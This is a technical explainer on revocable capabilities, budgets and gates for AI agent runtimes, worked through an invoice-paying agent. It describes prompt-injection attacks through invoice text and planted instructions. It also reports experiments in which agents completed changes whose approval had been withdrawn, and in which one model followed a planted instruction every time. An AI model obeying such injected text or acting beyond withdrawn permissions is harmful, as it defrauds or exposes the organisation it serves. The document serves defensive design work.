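# Revocable Capabilities and Resource Budgets in AI Agent Runtimes

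## Agents, capabilities and budgets: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, for example to search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill. The model itself only produces text. The agent runtime is the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out the tool calls it generates, and enforces limits on the model and its tool calls. The runtime controls what an agent may do by giving it capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and the operations its holder may perform on it, such as reading one folder. The runtime controls how much an agent may use by giving it budgets, which are caps on totals such as tool calls, dollars spent or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

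Take an invented example. At the end of November a company sets an agent to reconcile 40 supplier invoices. For each one the agent opens the invoice, compares it with the purchase order and, if the two match, pays the supplier. It may also start sub-agents, further agents that each take a share of the batch. The company gives it the following:

| What the agent holds | Terms |
|---|---|
| Invoice capability | Read November's invoices and purchase orders in the invoice store |
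| Payment capability | Pay suppliers on an approved list from one bank account, at most $5,000 per payment |
| Token budget | 3 million tokens |
| Tool-call budget | 150 calls |
| Payment budget | $60,000 in total |

### One step of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The runtime assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call. The runtime executes the requested call, appends its output to the prompt and queries the model again.

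The text that the model reads on a given pass is its context. When the invoice agent reaches invoice 17, the model reads the context so far and writes a request to open the file. The runtime fetches the file and adds its text to the context. On the next pass, the model reads that text too, whoever wrote it.

One such pass is a step. (Vendors tend to say "turn", but they disagree about what it means. Bolin's turn runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply and can contain hundreds of tool calls, while in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, every round trip is a turn.) A step has a reasoning phase, in which the model reads its context and generates text, a plan or a proposed tool call, and an execution phase, in which the runtime carries out the call and returns the result. These phases are different from the "planner" and "executor"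 in some agent designs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes executors that are themselves language models, so these executors have their own reasoning phases.

Model reasoning and tool execution take time and resources in different proportions. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of agents running in sandboxed containers, reasoning took 40–45% of a task's total time and tool execution took 13–24%. Starting the container and the agent took the rest. Reasoning uses tokens, while a tool call may use only processor time, memory or money. The call's result then uses tokens when it enters the context and again at every later step, because it stays there. Suppose each of the 40 invoices takes three calls and each result adds 1,000 tokens. A single agent would read about 7 million tokens of results over the run, most of them repeatedly.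 Four sub-agents with ten invoices each would read under 2 million between them. Bolin notes that providers limit this growth by caching the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which makes the computation for long runs grow roughly in line with their length.

### Capabilities and their lookalikes

Several older and more familiar things look like capabilities, and an agent's developer can easily take one for the other.

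The mechanism closest to a capability is the access-control list, a list kept with a resource that states who may use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains the relation with a table that has a row for every program or user and a column for every resource. An access-control list is a column, and the capabilities that one program holds are a row. Both contain the same information, but they work differently in use. Under a list, a program refers to a resource by a bare name, such as a file path or an account number. Anybody can supply a name, so the system separately checks whether the caller has permission. A capability combines the name and the permission, so a program that lacks the permission has no way to refer to the resource.

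Callers also have to be named on a list in advance. Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that treated each running process as a separate caller; such systems group processes under a user account. This is a problem when an agent starts four sub-agents mid-task, because the list would probably have one entry for "finance agent", and all four would get everything the finance agent has.

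A password or API key is a secret string that gives access to whoever presents it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that a service receiving an API key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. A key also usually gives access to a whole account. The distinction between keys and capabilities is not entirely sharp, since some capability systems also represent a capability as a secret string of bits. Miller and colleagues observe that such capabilities can travel anywhere data can. This matters for an agent because anything in the model's context can appear in its output. It is safer for the runtime to keep the capability in its own records and show the model only a handle, an opaque identifier that is useless anywhere else and works only while those records show the grant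 as active.

A role is a set of permissions attached to a job title. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions stay the same even though they should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. Agents also have roles in a looser sense, as when a prompt tells the model that it is a research analyst. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) holds that such a prompt steers the model but cannot enforce anything, since a model playing a research analyst can still write a valid order to buy shares.

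The tool menu is the list of tool names, descriptions and parameters that the runtime sends to the model. Including a tool lets the model request it, but doesn't mean the runtime should run the call. The settings can be misleading: in Anthropic's toolkit, "allowed tools" lists the tools that run without approval, while the others remain available but need it. To block a tool outright, a developer has to put it on a different list. Changing permissions mid-task by editing the menu is also awkward, because in Codex any change to the menu invalidates the cache and makes the next model call more expensive.

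A capability can still be too broad. One that covers "the email system" lets its holder write to anyone about anything. Even a narrow one can permit operations outside the current task. The invoice agent's payment capability permits a payment of $4,900 to an approved supplier, whether or not the company owes it. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a capability determines whether an agent may request an operation on a resource, and a separate document written by the host determines whether the operation falls within the current task.

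### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most software doesn't use capabilities. A program runs under an account, and every request it makes draws on all of that account's rights. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program opens a file, for example, it presents no credential for that particular file, and the request succeeds or fails based on the account's rights. The program can therefore use all of its rights at any time, including those its current task doesn't need.

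*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of what goes wrong, a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

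No check failed in this story. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not specify which one it meant to use for each file. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have the user pass it a capability for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass, and so cannot attempt the trick. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that holds several keys and tries each until one works is as easy to confuse as before.

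The invoice agent is also a deputy. It has the company's authority to make payments, and it works on documents written by outsiders. But capabilities help it less than they helped Hardy's compiler. The compiler had separate, fixed lines of code for writing statistics and debugging output, and each could use its own capability. A language model reads the company's instructions and the supplier's text in a single context, and it chooses which capability to use based on all of it.

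### Prompt injection and the gate

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as a line of white text on an invoice saying that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the model acts on them as though they came from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the problem may never have a complete fix. SQL injection could be defeated because databases can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the text so far, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

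Training models to resist prompt injection helps, but some attacks still succeed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed on some attempts, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Contestants could also read the whole conversation before attacking, which real attackers seldom can. Still, at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who submits 200 doctored invoices should expect one to work on average, which may be all the attacker needs.

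This is the reason to use a gate, which is trusted code outside the model that checks every tool call before it runs. If the check were a sentence in the prompt, such as "never pay an unknown account", the model would process it together with the injected text, which could override it. The gate takes no instructions from the invoice. It compares each proposed call with the agent's capabilities, so its answer to a given call doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text was. When the gate refuses a call, the model normally receives the refusal as the call's result. Anthropic notes that its model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

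*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds a gate on this pattern. For each proposed call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token, which ties the permission to one agent, session, action and resource. A gateway checks the token before passing the call on. In the paper's sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The recipient must also appear in a source that the policy's author marked as trusted, so the agent can't send money to an account number found only in a document it read. On two public collections of prompt-injection attacks, the gate lowered the attack success rate for both models tested, and to zero for GPT-5.4. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall to zero across about 2,000 attacked cases.

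The guarantee depends on the quality of the policy, and Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the gate cannot make up for a source that the policy's author wrongly trusted. Surapani and colleagues find that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the resource is harder to bypass but often has little more to go on than a valid credential. A gate also has to cover every tool, and in real products it doesn't always. The sandbox in Codex, for example, covers the command-line tool that Codex supplies, but tools that users connect from outside have to enforce their own limits.

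### Budgets, rate limits and permissions

A dishonest supplier on the approved list could raise a $490 invoice to $4,900, alter the text so that the model overlooks the mismatch, and get past a gate that checks only the recipient and the ceiling. The budget would then limit the loss.

A permission determines whether an agent may take an action, a rate limit how often it may act, and a budget how much its actions may add up to. The invoice agent needs all three. With a rate limit of ten payments a minute and no budget, it could pay out $3 million in an hour without breaking a rule. With a payment budget of $60,000 and no rate limit, it could make twelve wrong payments of $5,000 in a few seconds before it had to stop. Even with $30,000 left in its budget, the agent may not pay a supplier who is not on the list, because unspent budget confers no permission. A budget can't distinguish legitimate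 payments from fraudulent ones any better than a rate limit can, but it caps the total loss.

An agent uses several resources that don't convert neatly into one another, so their budgets need different units. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) treats model tokens as the main resource and separately limits the number of tool calls, their duration and the size of their results. Anthropic's toolkit can cap tool-use round trips and dollars spent, but sets neither cap by default. The dollar cap includes what sub-agents spend, and once spending reaches it, the agent cannot start another sub-agent. The invoice agent has a payment budget as well as a token budget because the money it pays suppliers is separate from the cost of running it.

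Suppose the agent has worked through 20 of the 40 invoices when the finance manager learns that someone has broken into a supplier's mailbox. She wants to revoke the payment capability at once but let the reconciliation continue. By then the agent has passed the capability to two sub-agents, and one payment is already on its way to the bank. How can the runtime withdraw the capability from all three agents mid-task, and how soon does it actually stop working?

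Invoice 23 is a 90-page scan. Opening it takes one tool call and a minute of processing, its text then adds tens of thousands of tokens to the context, and paying it incurs a bank fee. Which account does each of these count against, and what should happen when one account is used up while the others are still full?

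## How a capability can be made revocable

Designers of capability-based operating systems had run into the finance manager's problem by the early 1970s, and for decades afterwards some computer scientists thought it had no solution.

*Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974), a doctoral thesis, gives an example from a typical system of the time. Program A gives program B a capability for an object X by copying its own capability into B's memory. Later A trusts B less and sends a weaker capability as a replacement. But B can keep the old one, so A has to assume that B has the rights of both. B may also have passed copies to other programs, and since the capability is all that B needs to reach X, B can go on using it without asking A. Redell concludes that in such a system "privileges once granted can never be revoked".

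He considered three obvious repairs. A could search B's memory and weaken every copy, but only if A controls B completely, and B could move copies during the search or might already have sent some elsewhere. The system could mark a capability as uncopyable, but then B couldn't even pass it as an argument to another program, which makes it nearly useless. Or the owner of X could change X's identifying number, but that would void every capability for X at once, including those held by programs the owner still trusts.

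Miller and colleagues call the belief that capabilities can't be revoked the Irrevocability Myth, and quote a 2001 paper that still declared revocation "infeasible" for capabilities in the form of unforgeable references. They accept the argument's premises that only the holder can remove a capability and that the capability alone is enough for access. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the grantor can hand over a capability for a go-between instead of the resource itself, and later switch the go-between off. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, trace the supposed proofs to analyses of the access graph alone, which shows which program holds a reference to what but not how a program in the middle behaves.

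The myth that capabilities can't be revoked is true if capabilities are modeled as keys that people copy and hand around. In that model, a resource can't hold the key to another resource, so nobody can build an intermediary that passes on requests and can later be shut off. Miller and colleagues give the signed certificate as a real-world example, since its holder can copy it to anyone.

Redell described the go-between in 1974, the CAP-III system later implemented it, and two other capability operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, made it fast. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at Auckland, complained on a mailing list in 2015 that the paper proposed theoretical solutions that might not work in practice, but revocation, at least, has worked in these systems.

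### The forwarder and the membrane

To give the invoice agent a revocable payment capability, the runtime can proceed like this:

1. It keeps the real capability for the bank account to itself.
2. It creates a pair of small objects, F and R. F passes every message to R, and R passes it to the account.
3. It gives F to the agent and keeps R.
4. The agent pays suppliers through F and passes F on to its two sub-agents.
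5. When the finance manager revokes the payment capability, the runtime tells R to stop forwarding, and R drops its reference to the account.

All three agents still hold F, but requests sent through F no longer reach anything. The invoice capability has its own pair, so the reconciliation continues. Switching R off doesn't affect the payment already on its way to the bank, because that payment has passed through R.

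To be able to cut off one sub-agent and keep the other, the agent can put a second pair between F and that sub-agent. Redell's version of the scheme allows such chains. It stores the real capability in a tiny segment of memory and gives the recipient a marked reference to that segment. On every use, the system follows the chain of links and allows only the rights that every link allows, so each distributor along the chain can weaken or cut the access it passed on. Redell worried that following the chain on every access would be too slow, and noticed that a careless program could join a chain into a loop and hang the system. KeyKOS and EROS save time by caching the end of the chain. For an agent, the delay hardly matters because each payment already involves a model call and a request to a bank.

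The go-between can also be a full program that applies any rule its author likes, which Redell calls a caretaker. A caretaker for the bank account could enforce the approved list and the $5,000 ceiling as well as provide the off switch. Karp remarks in a mailing-list discussion, *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026), that caretakers are an option in any capability system.

A forwarder controls only what passes through it. Suppose the bank's software answers a request for the supplier list with 30 objects, each with its own "pay" function. Those objects are direct references, so they keep working after R has stopped. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every object that crosses it, in either direction, in a forwarder controlled by the same switch. When the agent sends a wrapped supplier back as part of a request, the membrane has to recognise its own wrapper and remove it.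 JavaScript has revocable forwarders built in, and Van Cutsem (2016) notes in *Proxies and preventExtensions* that only the code that creates one receives the function that revokes it. That code can give others a wrapped version of the function, such as one that writes a log entry first.

Most agent tools return text, which needs no wrapping unless it grants access by itself, as with a private download link that opens for anyone who has it. To provide a true membrane, a runtime has to find such links in tool results and replace them with handles.

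### The derivation tree

A forwarder makes revocation a single switch by adding an extra step to every call. The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core with machine-checked proofs of correctness, keeps calls direct and does the work at revocation. The kernel stores capabilities in tables outside programs' own memory, and a program refers to a capability by the address of its slot. When a program copies a capability, or creates a copy with fewer rights, the kernel records the new one as a child of the old one in a capability derivation tree. The "revoke" operation deletes everything derived from a chosen capability, in every program's table, but leaves the capability itself intact.

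Redell thought this search impractical, but the tree makes it practical by recording where the copies went. For the invoice agent, the runtime would hold the original payment capability and the three agents would hold derived ones. A single revoke empties all three slots, and the next payment request fails because it refers to an empty slot.

An ordinary original capability in seL4 can have only one level of derived capabilities, so a copy of a copy becomes a sibling of the first copy. Capabilities for the channels that programs use to exchange messages get one extra level. A message to the seL4 mailing list, *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, describes the effect of the one-level limit on three programs. If A grants to B and B grants to C, A can revoke both copies, but B can't revoke C's alone. The runtime could therefore stop all the payments, but the invoice agent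 couldn't revoke one sub-agent's access. An agent runtime that keeps its grants in a database can avoid this limit by recording each grant's parent in a column, which allows a tree of any depth.

The seL4 manual also warns that a revoke may stop halfway if it destroys the thread performing it or the storage that holds the capability it started from. An agent runtime can have the same problem if it carries out revocation as one of the agent's own tool calls. The revoking code should run outside the branch of capabilities that it revokes.

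KasperskyOS, another operating system with such a tree, keeps dead references after revocation. According to Kaspersky's *Revoking handles*, any function that receives one returns an error specific to revoked handles. An agent would also benefit from a specific error, because a model that reads "this permission was withdrawn" has less reason to retry than one that reads "not found".

### Epochs, leases and use counts

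If each grant has an epoch number, the runtime can revoke every copy of a handle without tracking the copies. Suppose the invoice agent's payment grant is at epoch 7. The runtime records a 7 with every handle it issues under the grant, and on each call the gate compares the handle's number with the grant's current one. To revoke the handles, the runtime raises the current number to 8. All three agents' handles then fail, and revoking 3,000 agents' handles would take the same work. If one sub-agent should still be able to make payments, the runtime issues it a new handle under epoch 8.

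This is Redell's method of changing the object's number, and its precision depends on what the number covers. If the whole bank account has one epoch, stopping the invoice agent also stops the payroll software. If each sub-agent has its own epoch, the runtime can stop any of them separately but must store more numbers. The new epoch also has to survive a crash, because a runtime that restarted with the old epoch of 7 would accept every revoked handle again. The shutdown procedure in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore begins by durably recording the change of epoch.

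The timing of the gate's check also matters. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a gate for coding agents that ties each handle to a task, an epoch, a resource and a kind of effect. The test system handles one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro warns that if a runtime runs calls in parallel, the gate must check the handle again immediately before the side effect. Otherwise, a revocation stops new approvals but not calls the gate approved just before it.

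A lease is a capability that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* makes the lifetime part of the capability, along with the resource, the operation and the conditions of use. In this 2026 design, the runtime removes expired capabilities from the agent's set, and a capability passed to a sub-agent can't outlast the parent agent's. With five-minute leases, the finance manager can revoke the agents' payment capabilities by telling the runtime to stop renewing them. No message has to reach the agents, but payments can continue for up to five minutes.

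Leases have to be renewed. An eight-hour run on five-minute leases needs about 96 renewals for each capability, and a missed one interrupts legitimate work. But unlike the other mechanisms, a lease still ends access when nobody can revoke it, for example because the runtime's controller has crashed or the finance manager's office has lost its connection. Zhu and Wang mention credentials kept alive by a regular "heartbeat" signal for the same reason.

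A use count limits how many operations a capability allows, while a lease limits how long it lasts. seL4 has a built-in capability with a count of one. When one program calls another and waits for the answer, the kernel creates a capability to reply and invalidates it as soon as the called program has used it. The invoice agent might get a payment capability good for five payments, after which it has to ask for another five. The finance manager revokes the capability by refusing the next batch, but the agent can still make any payments left in the current one. Unlike with a lease, idle time doesn't use up the capability, but a hijacked agent can make all five payments in seconds.

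The counter has to be in one place. If each of the three agents had its own copy of the capability with its own count of five, they could make 15 payments in total. Counts therefore work poorly with credentials that holders can copy freely.

Designers usually combine these limits. The sample banking policy in AgentCap allowed one call within 30 seconds, which is both a lease and a use count. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives each capability a validity period and a limit on repeated use, and gives each resource that an agent acquires its own set of epochs.

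### Handles and signed tokens

The gate can check whether a capability is still valid in two ways. With a handle, it looks up the grant in the runtime's table on every call. The table row serves as R in the forwarder pair, and deleting it ends the access. A signed token contains its own terms and a cryptographic proof that an authorised issuer wrote them, so any service with the right key can check the proof itself. This appeals to companies that build software from many small services, because one user's request can trigger hundreds of internal calls, and a central lookup for each would be a bottleneck.

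The most common kind is the signed JSON Web Token, or JWT, a list of claims such as the holder's name and an expiry time with the issuer's signature. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons*, add the ability to narrow a token without going back to the issuer. They rest on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message, so that nobody without the key can produce the code. The bank picks a secret key K and a random identifier, and computes the first signature:

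s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To add a restriction, or caveat, such as "at most $5,000 per payment", the bank uses the old signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $5,000 per payment")

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature. The invoice agent can add a caveat for a sub-agent ("invoices 21 to 30 only") by computing s₂ from s₁, with no call to the bank. The sub-agent can't remove that caveat, because it would need s₁, which it never received. The bank checks the macaroon by recomputing the chain from K. Anyone with K could forge macaroons, so the bank can't share it, and no other service can do the check.

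Biscuit, now an Eclipse Foundation project, keeps offline narrowing but uses public-key signatures, so any service can check a token. Karp points out that the holder of a random handle, by contrast, has to go back and exchange it for a narrower one. This adds little work for an agent runtime, which starts the sub-agents anyway and can issue their handles at the same time.

Signed tokens are very similar to the copied keys for which the irrevocability argument was valid. An offline check depends only on the token, the key, the request and the verifier's clock, and revocation changes none of these. Suppose the finance manager revokes the agent's token at 3 o'clock. At five past three, the verifier has the same inputs it would have had if she hadn't revoked it, so it must give the same answer. It therefore can't accept the token while it is valid and refuse it once she has revoked it. The clock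 lets the verifier refuse the token only when it expires, which happens at the same time whether or not she revoked it.

A verifier can detect that a signed token has been revoked only if it has some input that the revocation changed. Biscuit's documentation lists revocation as a non-goal because it "requires external state management". Attesto, a library that issues JWTs, recommends either giving tokens a short lifetime or having the service that receives them check a list of revoked tokens.

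How a macaroon can be revoked depends on where the bank keeps its key. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that the bank may store each key in a database and let the macaroon's identifier point to the row. Deleting the row revokes the macaroon and every narrower copy derived from it, but the bank has to maintain the database. The bank may instead encrypt the key inside the identifier, which removes the need for a database but leaves no row to delete. Another option is a caveat that requires a fresh statement from a revocation-checking service. The agent has to fetch that statement and present it with its request, so the agent does the lookup instead of the bank.

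A verifier can also check a revocation list, but its information is only as recent as its last copy of the list. *Token revocation list*, a page in the documentation for the time-series database Warp 10, describes a server that checks for changes every 60 seconds by default. Until the server loads its first list after starting, it may accept a revoked token unless the operator has turned on a stricter option. Ratify, which issues signed certificates to agents, has verifiers fetch a signed list at short intervals, and the list in its example is valid for an hour. The verifier checks every certificate in the chain against the list, so revoking the invoice agent's certificate also stops the two sub-agents below it.

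A sensible design uses handles inside the runtime and signed tokens only for calls that leave it. The gate has to inspect every call anyway, and a table lookup takes almost no time compared with a model call. Because the agents hold only handles, the finance manager can stop the payments without asking the bank for anything.

### Revocation when the network fails

| Mechanism | Who must be reachable | Cost per call | How precisely it withdraws one grant | If the network fails |
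|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarder or membrane | The forwarder, on every call | One extra hop per link | One grant and all copies of it | An agent cut off from the forwarder can't act; a manager cut off from it can't revoke |
| Derivation tree | The kernel or runtime that stores the capabilities | A table lookup | One branch, if the tree records enough levels | Works only where a single system holds every copy |
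| Epoch | Whoever stores the current number | One comparison | Everything under that number | A verifier with an old number accepts revoked handles |
| Lease | Nobody until renewal, then the issuer | A clock check | One grant, at the end of its term | Access continues to the end of the term, then stops |
| Use count | Whoever keeps the counter | One update to the counter | One grant, when its uses run out | Calls stop, unless the counter is local to the agent |
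| Signed token with a revocation list | The source of the list, at each refresh | A signature check and a list lookup | One token, plus its descendants if the verifier checks each link | The verifier relies on its last list |

With the first mechanism, the effect of a lost connection depends on where it occurs. An agent that loses its connection to the gate or the table can't pay anyone, which is inconvenient but safe. If the finance manager loses the connection to the runtime, every handle stays live and the agents keep making payments. A service that checks tokens against a list it can no longer refresh must either refuse everyone or rely on old information.

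For the invoice agent, a handle with a five-minute lease covers both cases. If the finance manager can reach the runtime, she can delete the grant, and payments stop at the next check. If she can't, payments stop within five minutes, as long as renewing the lease requires a signal from her. A timer inside the runtime would keep renewing the lease while she was cut off.

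## Withdrawing a capability when its subtask ends

The finance manager revoked the payment capability because someone had broken into a supplier's mailbox, but most capabilities should end simply because the agent has finished the subtask that needed them. Suppose invoice 12 shows a higher price than the purchase order, and the runtime grants the agent read access to the supplier's contract to check whether it allows the increase. It does, and the agent pays. If the runtime doesn't withdraw the access, the agent can still read the contract when it reaches invoice 35, which contains hidden instructions to copy the contract's prices into a payment reference that a rival supplier will see.

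Santos-Grueiro uses the term "lingering authority" for a permission that was right for one subtask and stays usable after the subtask ends. The runtime correctly granted access to the contract, so a check at the time of granting can't catch the problem.

A lease is a poor remedy because subtasks don't end at predictable times. A ten-minute lease on the contract is too long if the agent settles the price question in one minute and too short if it needs twenty. Surapani and colleagues describe both failures, a token that stays valid after its task ends and a token that expires during one.

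Few systems automatically end a permission when its subtask ends. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) describe a permission system for agents that use web services and web pages, and acknowledge that its permissions last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent write to one calendar date so that it can move a meeting, the agent can later delete any other event on that date. Removing a permission may not end the access, either. If the user granted read access to October and then to the whole year, the agent can still read October after the October permission is removed. In Copilot CLI, a coding agent from GitHub, one command revokes every permission the user has granted in the session, but the user has to remember to type it, and it also revokes permissions for current work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found only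 a few recent works on permissions. These offer ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them while the agent works.

Stale approvals have also caused security bugs in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products. In five of them, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. In one, the product ran a script whose contents had changed since the user approved it.

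### How PORTICO closes a grant

PORTICO (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) ends a coding agent's temporary grants when certain events occur in the task. In the paper's running example, an agent must carry an optional timeout setting from a project's API file to its serialization file, which converts data into a form programs can store or send.

Before the run, someone writes a task contract, a file that fixes what the agent may hold and when. For this task it contains:

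- the initial permissions: read and edit the API file and its test file, and run that test;
- a grant available on request: read and edit the serialization file, and read its test file;
- the events that end this grant: the tests pass, the subtask is complete, or the current phase of the work ends;
- the prohibitions: no reading the packaging notes, no changing the list of dependencies, no contact with any network host.

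The run then goes like this:

1. The gate issues handles for the initial permissions only.
2. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, which look relevant but aren't. The gate refuses.
3. The agent requests access to the serialization file. The gate finds a matching rule in the contract, checks that the rule applies in the current phase, and records a grant.
4. At the next step, the agent's list of usable handles includes new ones for the serialization file and its test, each tied to the grant's epoch. The request itself read nothing.
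5. The agent reads and edits the serialization file through its handle.
6. The gate runs the tests, and they pass. Before considering the agent's next call, the gate closes the grant and takes the new handles off the list.
7. The agent presents the old handle again. The gate refuses, and nothing reaches the file.

After step 6, the context still contains the file's name and the text the model read from the file, but the agent can no longer open it using the name alone. The API file and its test stay available throughout, so the agent can continue the task.

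Coding agents can bypass handles through the command line, where a command can name any file. PORTICO tries to infer which files, hosts and packages each command would touch, and compares them with the capabilities the agent currently holds. If PORTICO can't classify a command, it refuses the command or asks for explicit approval. It can't stop commands that reach the system without passing through the gate.

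### Who may say that a subtask is over

The gate needs some signal that the subtask has ended, and PORTICO accepts such signals only from sources that the model doesn't control.

| Event | Source | Effect on a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | A test process that the gate launched | Can close it |
| Subtask completed, or new phase begun | The orchestrator, the ordinary program that steers the workflow | Can close it, or allow a new grant after closure |
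| Approval or revocation | A person who has logged in | Can open or close it |
| Request for access | The model | Picks a rule in the contract for the gate to check |
| Statement that the subtask is finished, or a reason for needing access | The model | None |

The model's statements have no effect on when a grant ends, because the model may be repeating someone else's words. If writing "I still need the contract" kept a grant open, hidden text on an invoice could keep it open by getting the model to write that sentence. Restricting what the model may write doesn't solve this. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, imagine a workflow that asks a source to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft may leave the company. That one-word answer can still release confidential data, so the system has to check whether the source has the right to make the decision.

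For the same reason, a closed grant stays closed until a new trusted event occurs. The agent can request the serialization file again, but a better argument won't make the gate reopen the finished subtask.

PORTICO also ignores a model's claim that it has finished, which is stricter than necessary. Closing a grant only removes rights, so a false "finished" message can interrupt legitimate work but can't expose anything. A runtime could let the model give up permissions early, as long as it doesn't rely on the model to do so.

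The test result is a weaker signal than the table suggests. The model can't fake a pass, because the gate launches the tests, but the agent writes the code under test. A hijacked agent could keep its access to the serialization file by leaving a bug in it. The contract's other closing events limit this risk, because the orchestrator ends the phase whether or not the tests pass. The invoice agent has a better signal. The runtime could close access to the supplier's contract when the bank confirms payment of invoice 12, or when the runtime hands the agent invoice 13.

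### Hiding the capability or refusing the call

To withdraw a capability, PORTICO removes its handle from the list that the model chooses from in the reasoning phase. If the agent still presents the old handle in the execution phase, the gate rejects it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already does both. A rule that denies the whole command-line tool removes it from the model's context, while a rule that denies only file-deleting commands leaves the tool in place and blocks those commands when the model attempts them. The program enforces both kinds of rule, and instructions in the prompt can't loosen them.

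The runtime protects the file by refusing calls at execution, since a model can write out a handle it saw earlier. To test whether hiding actions adds anything, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that kept a broad range of actions visible but used the same grants, closing events and execution checks. On four tasks that continued after a grant had closed, with five runs each, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden proposals and the broad version blocked 84. On eight other tasks that required extra access, PORTICO blocked 48 and the broad version blocked 39. Neither version carried out a forbidden action in either set of tasks.

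So hiding made no measurable difference to safety, and its effect on wasted attempts went in both directions. The first result is also narrower than it looks, because both versions completed only 5 of their 20 runs, and all 17 extra blocked proposals came from runs that failed.

The quality of the check at execution mattered much more. A third version showed the model a broad range of actions and checked them against coarser rules. It completed all 20 runs but carried out ten forbidden actions.

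Hiding handles also invalidates the cache each time the tool menu changes. Manus' *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, written by developers of a commercial agent, advises leaving tool definitions in place mid-task and preventing the model from choosing them (under "Mask, Don't Remove"). A runtime could instead hide handles by listing only the live ones at the end of the context, where an update leaves the earlier text unchanged.

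With web pages there is mostly no choice, because an agent that can see a page has already read it. Sharma and Grossman's system puts a dark box over the parts of a page that the agent has no permission for before the agent sees them. It checks again whenever the page or the permissions change, so removing a calendar permission mid-task covers the calendar.

Another option is simply to tell the model that it has lost a permission. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro tested this on 18 small tasks in which an agent prepared a change to a record and then made it. The prompt allowed the change only while its approval, and the facts behind the approval, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those facts. Each model faced 36 such runs without a notice and 36 with one:

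| Model | Unauthorised changes completed, no notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |

The first column partly reflects the set-up, because in 22 of the 36 runs the model's tools couldn't have revealed the change. In the second column, the stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice that arrived in time, but Gemma still went ahead in more than a quarter of its runs. When the service itself checked the approval at the moment of writing, no unauthorised change went through for any model. The design guaranteed this result, since the check and the scoring used the same rule. A runtime should send a notice because it adds little overhead and reduces failed attempts, but the runtime still has to check the call.

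### PORTICO against a copy that never revokes

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a copy of PORTICO that never closes a grant but is otherwise identical. It starts with the same permissions and makes the same grants at the same steps.

In ten runs, an agent tried to reread a temporary file after the subtask that needed it had ended. PORTICO blocked the read every time, and the copy allowed it every time. The agent completed the task in every run with both versions.

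In six further cases, a fixed script obtained a handle, used it once properly, and tried to write through it again after closure. PORTICO blocked all six late writes, and the copy allowed them all. Another six cases replaced the script with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and covered file changes, changes to a project's version history, and network requests to dummy hosts. The model used its handle once for the task and then read a planted instruction to use it again. PORTICO carried out none of the six unauthorised actions. The copy carried out all of them, which means the model followed the planted instruction every time.

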